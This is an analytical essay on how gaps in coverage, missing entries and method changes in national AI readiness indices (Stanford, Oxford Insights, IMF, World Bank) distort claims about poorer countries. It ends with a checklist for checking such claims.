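Gaps in the indices affect any claim that relies on them. Writers commonly treat a group of mostly rich countries as the world, underestimate the effect of income, assume a policy doesn't exist because it has no entry, or mistake a change in an index for a change in a country.

### When "the world" means 36 countries

Stanford's 36 countries can represent the world only if the other countries resemble them. The Oxford Insights index can be used to test this, because it scores those 36 and 159 others. In the January 2026 ranking by Iida and colleagues, the 36 include all of the top 20, and the lowest is Mexico, in 77th place, so Stanford covers none of the 118 countries below it.

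The table compares the two groups on policy capacity, the pillar that covers a government's AI strategy, funding and international cooperation.

| Policy capacity score | Stanford's 36 countries | All 195 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 88 | 34.5 |
| Lowest | 35 | 0 |
| Countries below 35 | 0 | 99 |

About half of the world's governments score lower than any of the 36, so a writer who looked only at those 36 could wrongly report that governments worldwide have well-developed AI policies.

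Averages labelled "global" have the same weakness. *Are We Ready for AI* compares Latin America and the Caribbean with the average for the other countries in each index, on a scale from 0 to 100. The region trails by 5 or 6 points on the three indices with the widest coverage (Oxford Insights, the IMF and the Global Index on Responsible AI). It trails by 19 points on the AGILE Index, which covers 40 countries, none of them low-income. The indices measure different things and include different Latin American countries, but part of the wider gap probably comes from comparing the region with a richer group of countries.

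### How leaving out poor countries hides the effect of income

In the invented data below, every doubling of a country's income adds 5 points to its AI score, and other causes, such as policy or language, add or subtract 10.

| Income per person | AI score |
|---|---|
| $500 | 15 |
| $1,000 | 0 |
| $2,000 | 5 |
| $4,000 | 30 |
| $8,000 | 35 |
| $16,000 | 20 |
| $32,000 | 25 |
| $64,000 | 50 |

Leaving the four poorest countries out of an index would change how much income appears to matter. The correlation in the next table measures how closely scores follow a pattern of rising by the same amount each time income doubles, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in scores that income accounts for.

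| | All eight countries | Richest four |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per doubling of income | 5 | 5 |
| Correlation between income and score | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Share of differences that income accounts for | 57% | 24% |

Income has the same effect in both columns. But the richest four countries span only three doublings of income, so income creates smaller differences among them, while the other causes matter as much as before. Someone who saw only those four could conclude that income is a minor factor.

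*Are We Ready for AI* tested how well income per person and location in Latin America together explain countries' scores in seven indices. They explained 39 percent of the variation in Oxford Insights' scores and 43 percent in the IMF's, but only 3 percent in Stanford's. The paper concludes from the generally weak correlations that higher income is "not necessarily a precondition for AI readiness". That may be true of individual countries, since Rwanda outranks some much richer ones, but Stanford's 3 percent is poor evidence for it because the tool includes no low-income countries.

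Stanford's figure is low partly because of its coverage and partly because its default ranking uses totals, which put China and India near the top despite their modest incomes per person. Repeating the Oxford Insights calculation with only Stanford's 36 countries would show how much of the difference comes from coverage.

Mandon compared the IMF's preparedness scores with the sophistication of each economy instead of its income. The correlation was 0.84 across 125 economies but 0.67 across the 69 middle-income ones. Mandon suggests that policy decisions matter more in middle-income countries, but some of that drop would happen anyway in a group with a narrower range of economies. A narrower range doesn't always lower the correlation, which was 0.83 among the 43 low- and lower-middle-income economies.

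### When a blank looks like "no policy"

According to Diallo and colleagues, the 2021 AI Index named only Kenya and Tunisia in its list of African AI strategies, and Stanford did not correct the list until its 2023 report. The list left out Mauritius and Egypt, whose strategies they date to 2018 and 2019 respectively.

The case of Mauritius is clear, but Egypt's is less certain. Iida and colleagues date Egypt's first strategy to 2020, while Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* dates it to 2021. If 2021 is right, the 2021 report may have come out too early to include the strategy. Such disagreements are common because a government may announce a strategy, approve it and publish the text in different years.

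The list also mixed finished strategies with planned ones. It included Kenya, which published its strategy only in 2025, and omitted Mauritius, which had had one for three years. Anyone comparing the number of African strategies across editions would have seen growth by 2023 that came partly from correcting the list.

### When the index changes and the country doesn't

A country's rank depends on how many others the index includes. The seven countries that returned to the Oxford Insights index in 2025 rank between 105th and 174th. Sierra Leone ranks 175th, but would rank 168th if the index had kept the 188 countries of 2024. The 2024 edition ranked five fewer countries than the 2023 edition, so a country near the bottom could have climbed up to five places that year without improving.

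Changing the weights can move a country just as far. According to UCLA, all pillars counted equally in the 2024 edition, but policy capacity now counts for 10 percent. Egypt, which scores the maximum 100 on policy capacity, ranks 52nd but would rank 44th if all six pillars counted equally for every country. The weights alone account for that difference, and the new question and indicators could have moved Egypt further in either direction.

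Ranking only the countries that appear in both editions removes the effect of changing membership, but not the effect of a new method. The fairest test is to score both years with the same indicators and weights. If the publisher hasn't done that, the two ranks are best treated as unrelated.

### The World Bank's search for "overperformers"

Mandon's study, published by the World Bank, looks for countries that are better prepared for AI than their economies would suggest. This could be more useful to a poor country than its distance from Singapore. The method has four steps:

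1. Take each country's score for 2023 from the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. It runs from 0 to 1 and averages four pillars: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics.
2. Measure the country's economic complexity, meaning how varied and sophisticated its exports and research are, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts preparedness from complexity, giving populous countries more weight. Mandon fits one line for all 125 economies with data, another for the 69 middle-income ones and a third for the 43 low- and lower-middle-income ones.
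4. Count a country as an overperformer if its score is above the line and also above a cutoff. The cutoffs are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, roughly the average scores of the groups concerned.

The 24 countries that pass are:

- **High-income:** Australia, Denmark, Finland, Hong Kong, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore and South Korea
- **Upper-middle-income:** Albania, China, Costa Rica, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Ukraine
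- **Low- and lower-middle-income:** Ghana, India, Morocco, Rwanda, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Viet Nam

An appendix table in the study mislabels eight countries. For example, it marks Brazil as an overperformer and China as not one, although the scores beside the labels show the opposite.

Twelve of the 125 economies were low-income, and Rwanda was the only one of them to pass. The cutoff was a major reason so few passed.

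| | Predicted score | Actual score | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 0.388 | 0.437 | +0.049 | Overperformer |
| Ghana | 0.394 | 0.425 | +0.031 | Overperformer |
| Burkina Faso | 0.243 | 0.312 | +0.069 | Above the line, below the cutoff |
| Tajikistan | 0.262 | 0.366 | +0.104 | Above the line, below the cutoff |
| Kenya | 0.483 | 0.445 | −0.038 | Above the cutoff, below the line |
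| Ethiopia | 0.419 | 0.254 | −0.165 | Below both |

Burkina Faso beat its prediction by more than Rwanda did. Six of the 12 low-income countries scored above their predictions, but five of those six scored under 0.4. A cutoff makes sense for finding models for other countries, since a score of 0.312 is still low. But the list doesn't mean that Rwanda is the only low-income country doing better than expected.

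The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, Mandon's summary for a wider audience, attributes the gaps above the line to deliberate policy. Those gaps also reflect everything else the line leaves out when it predicts preparedness from economic complexity. Kazakhstan exports mainly oil, gas and minerals, so its complexity score is low and the line predicts low preparedness. It could beat that prediction partly because exports are a poor guide to what its economy can do.

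The summary also calls regulation and ethics the top driver of overperformance in every income group and advises governments to start there. But in the study, digital infrastructure makes up the largest share of the score for upper-middle-income overperformers, at 28.8 percent, compared with 24.5 percent for regulation. These shares show what makes up a score, but not what caused it.

The regulation pillar contains no measure of AI law. The IMF's method note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, lists the pillar's measures as government effectiveness, citizens' voice and accountability, and how well the legal system adapts to digital business, all of which rely on perceptions. Rwanda's office for responsible AI may be a good idea, but it cannot have raised the country's score directly. The summary says Ghana has set up a similar office, although Ghana's 2023 strategy only recommended one.

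### What estimated data would do to the list

The IMF averages whichever indicators a country has instead of filling gaps with other countries' values. This amounts to assuming that the missing indicators would match the country's own average. In December 2024 it withdrew the overall scores of nine economies because each had at least one pillar with data for less than a quarter of its indicators. Three of the nine, Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan, are low-income. A pillar with data for just over a quarter of its indicators still counts toward the overall score.

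Mandon's study came out in February 2025 but still includes Afghanistan, Uzbekistan and Taiwan, three of the economies whose scores the IMF had withdrawn. None of them is among the 24. They affect the line, but probably only slightly, because the most populous countries influence it most.

Small errors could change which countries pass the 0.4 cutoff. Ghana clears it by 0.025. If missing data made one of its four pillars 0.1 too high, its total would be 0.025 too high, and its true score would be right at the cutoff. The IMF itself says the index is indicative and not meant for ranking, partly because so many of its indicators record perceptions.

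Applying the method to another index, as Mandon suggests is possible, would raise further problems if that index contained estimates:

- **Estimates from similar countries** would hide overperformers. Suppose a country is truly 0.06 above its prediction, its neighbours score about as predicted, and only 60 percent of its index is measured. Its published lead would be about 0.036.
- **Estimates from richer countries** would create overperformers. A poor country with little data would receive values typical of a richer one and appear to beat its prediction, though its government had done nothing.

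### How governments use their ranks

Governments often present a rise in the Oxford Insights index as a result of their own policy. Egypt's communications minister linked the country's rise to policies such as the second national AI strategy, according to Middle East AI News. Kazakhstan's AI ministry is the source of the news in The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness*. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation put the country's gain in the headline of *+14 spots in a year* (2025). Cambodia's telecommunications ministry spoke of "remarkable progress" in *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026), a report by the state news agency AKP.

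| | 2024 rank (of 188) | 2025 rank as first reported (of 195) | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 65 | 51 | 52 |
| Philippines | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| Kazakhstan | 76 | 60 | 58 |
| Ukraine | 54 | 40 | 41 |
| Cambodia | 145 | 118 | 118 |

These countries may well have improved, but their rises are weak evidence of it because the method changed. In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025), an official of the Saudi data and AI authority credits the country's first place in its region to a "deliberate whole-of-government approach". The authority runs much of that policy, so the official was partly judging the authority's own work.

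In a discussion prompted by the ranking, Cruz quotes a member of an AI business association who called the Philippines strong in policy capacity and governance but weak in infrastructure and public sector adoption. The low infrastructure score, 48.11, supports part of that assessment. But the country scored 70.84 on governance and 69.17 on adoption, a difference of less than two points. The governance score rose to 83.34 in the January version, which supports the contrast, but that score was not available in December.

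The clearest documented effect on strategy is in Uzbekistan, a lower-middle-income country. A presidential resolution of 14 October 2024, *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), adopted a strategy that runs to 2030. The government's summary, *Presidential Decree "Approval of the Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Development until 2030"*, lists a top-50 place in the Oxford Insights index among the targets. In August 2026 the president's office was still using the index to measure progress, reporting in *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) that the country had climbed 25 places to 62nd. Seventeen of those places came in the 2024 edition, before Oxford Insights rebuilt the index. Saudi Arabia's data and AI strategy similarly seeks a place among the world's top 15 countries in AI and the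 top 10 in an open-data index, according to *Are We Ready for AI*.

There is no comparable evidence for aid or investment. *Are We Ready for AI* argues that large budgets depend on index scores and that governments "invest for the index", but it traces no grant or investment to a rank. It also says that Latin American governments published strategies in English to gain visibility, but calls its evidence for this anecdotal. Rwanda and Nigeria rank fairly high for their incomes, and the Gates Foundation supports AI centres in both. But a foundation may choose a country for the same qualities that raise its rank, without looking at the rank.

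### The case for rankings

The best defence of these rankings is that they get governments to act. A minister who must explain a low rank has a reason to publish data, fund a strategy or find out which ministry is lagging. Oxford Insights also invites evidence from governments, which could fill gaps that researchers abroad would miss. If Saudi Arabia publishes more data to rise in an open-data index, the data are useful whatever the motive. Even *Are We Ready for AI*, which is mostly critical, would keep a composite index as a starting point for discussion and add optional modules suited to each country's priorities.

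The World Bank makes a good case for comparing similar countries. A government in 80th place may learn more from a higher-scoring country with a similar economy than from the leaders. Rough scores are good enough for this, because the comparison only has to suggest whose policies are worth studying.

The defence is weaker when the rank becomes the target. At present Uzbekistan scores about 56.1 and Chile, in 50th place, about 59.3. If other countries' scores stayed the same, Uzbekistan could reach the top 50 by raising policy capacity from 80.5 to 100 and governance from 79 to 88, without improving its infrastructure or its AI industry. The target also changed meaning after Uzbekistan adopted it. The 2024 edition, published that December, still measured readiness to use AI in public services, but the 2025 edition has a much broader scope. The strategy's other targets, such as ten AI laboratories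 and $1.5 billion in AI software and services, don't depend on a foreign firm's method.

A ranking also can't motivate a government that it leaves out, and no low-income country has a Stanford score. Asking these countries for data and helping them collect it would do more for them than a league table.

### Checking a claim before using it

1. Decide what the claim is about: use of AI, readiness, policy or AI activity. Check that the index measures that.
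2. Find the exact edition and its country list, and count the low-income countries. Lists are easy to misremember, even for critics of coverage. *Are We Ready for AI* says that Stanford's 2024 tool includes no Latin American country, but Brazil and Mexico are both in it.
3. For each poor country that matters to the claim, find out how much of its score is measured and what fills the gaps. If the publisher doesn't say, treat small differences as ties.
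4. Check any blank against another list and the government's own documents before writing "none".
5. For a change over time, use countries that appear in both editions and confirm that the indicators and weights are the same.
6. For a claim about income, state the range of incomes covered, and be wary of a weak correlation if the poorest countries are missing.
7. Put the limits in the sentence itself, since readers may never see a footnote.

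A claim that skips these checks might read: "Poor countries have not adopted AI, as their absence from the global rankings shows."

Stanford's November 2024 AI Vibrancy Tool covers 36 countries, none of them low-income, and doesn't count AI users, so it can't show how widely people in poor countries use AI.
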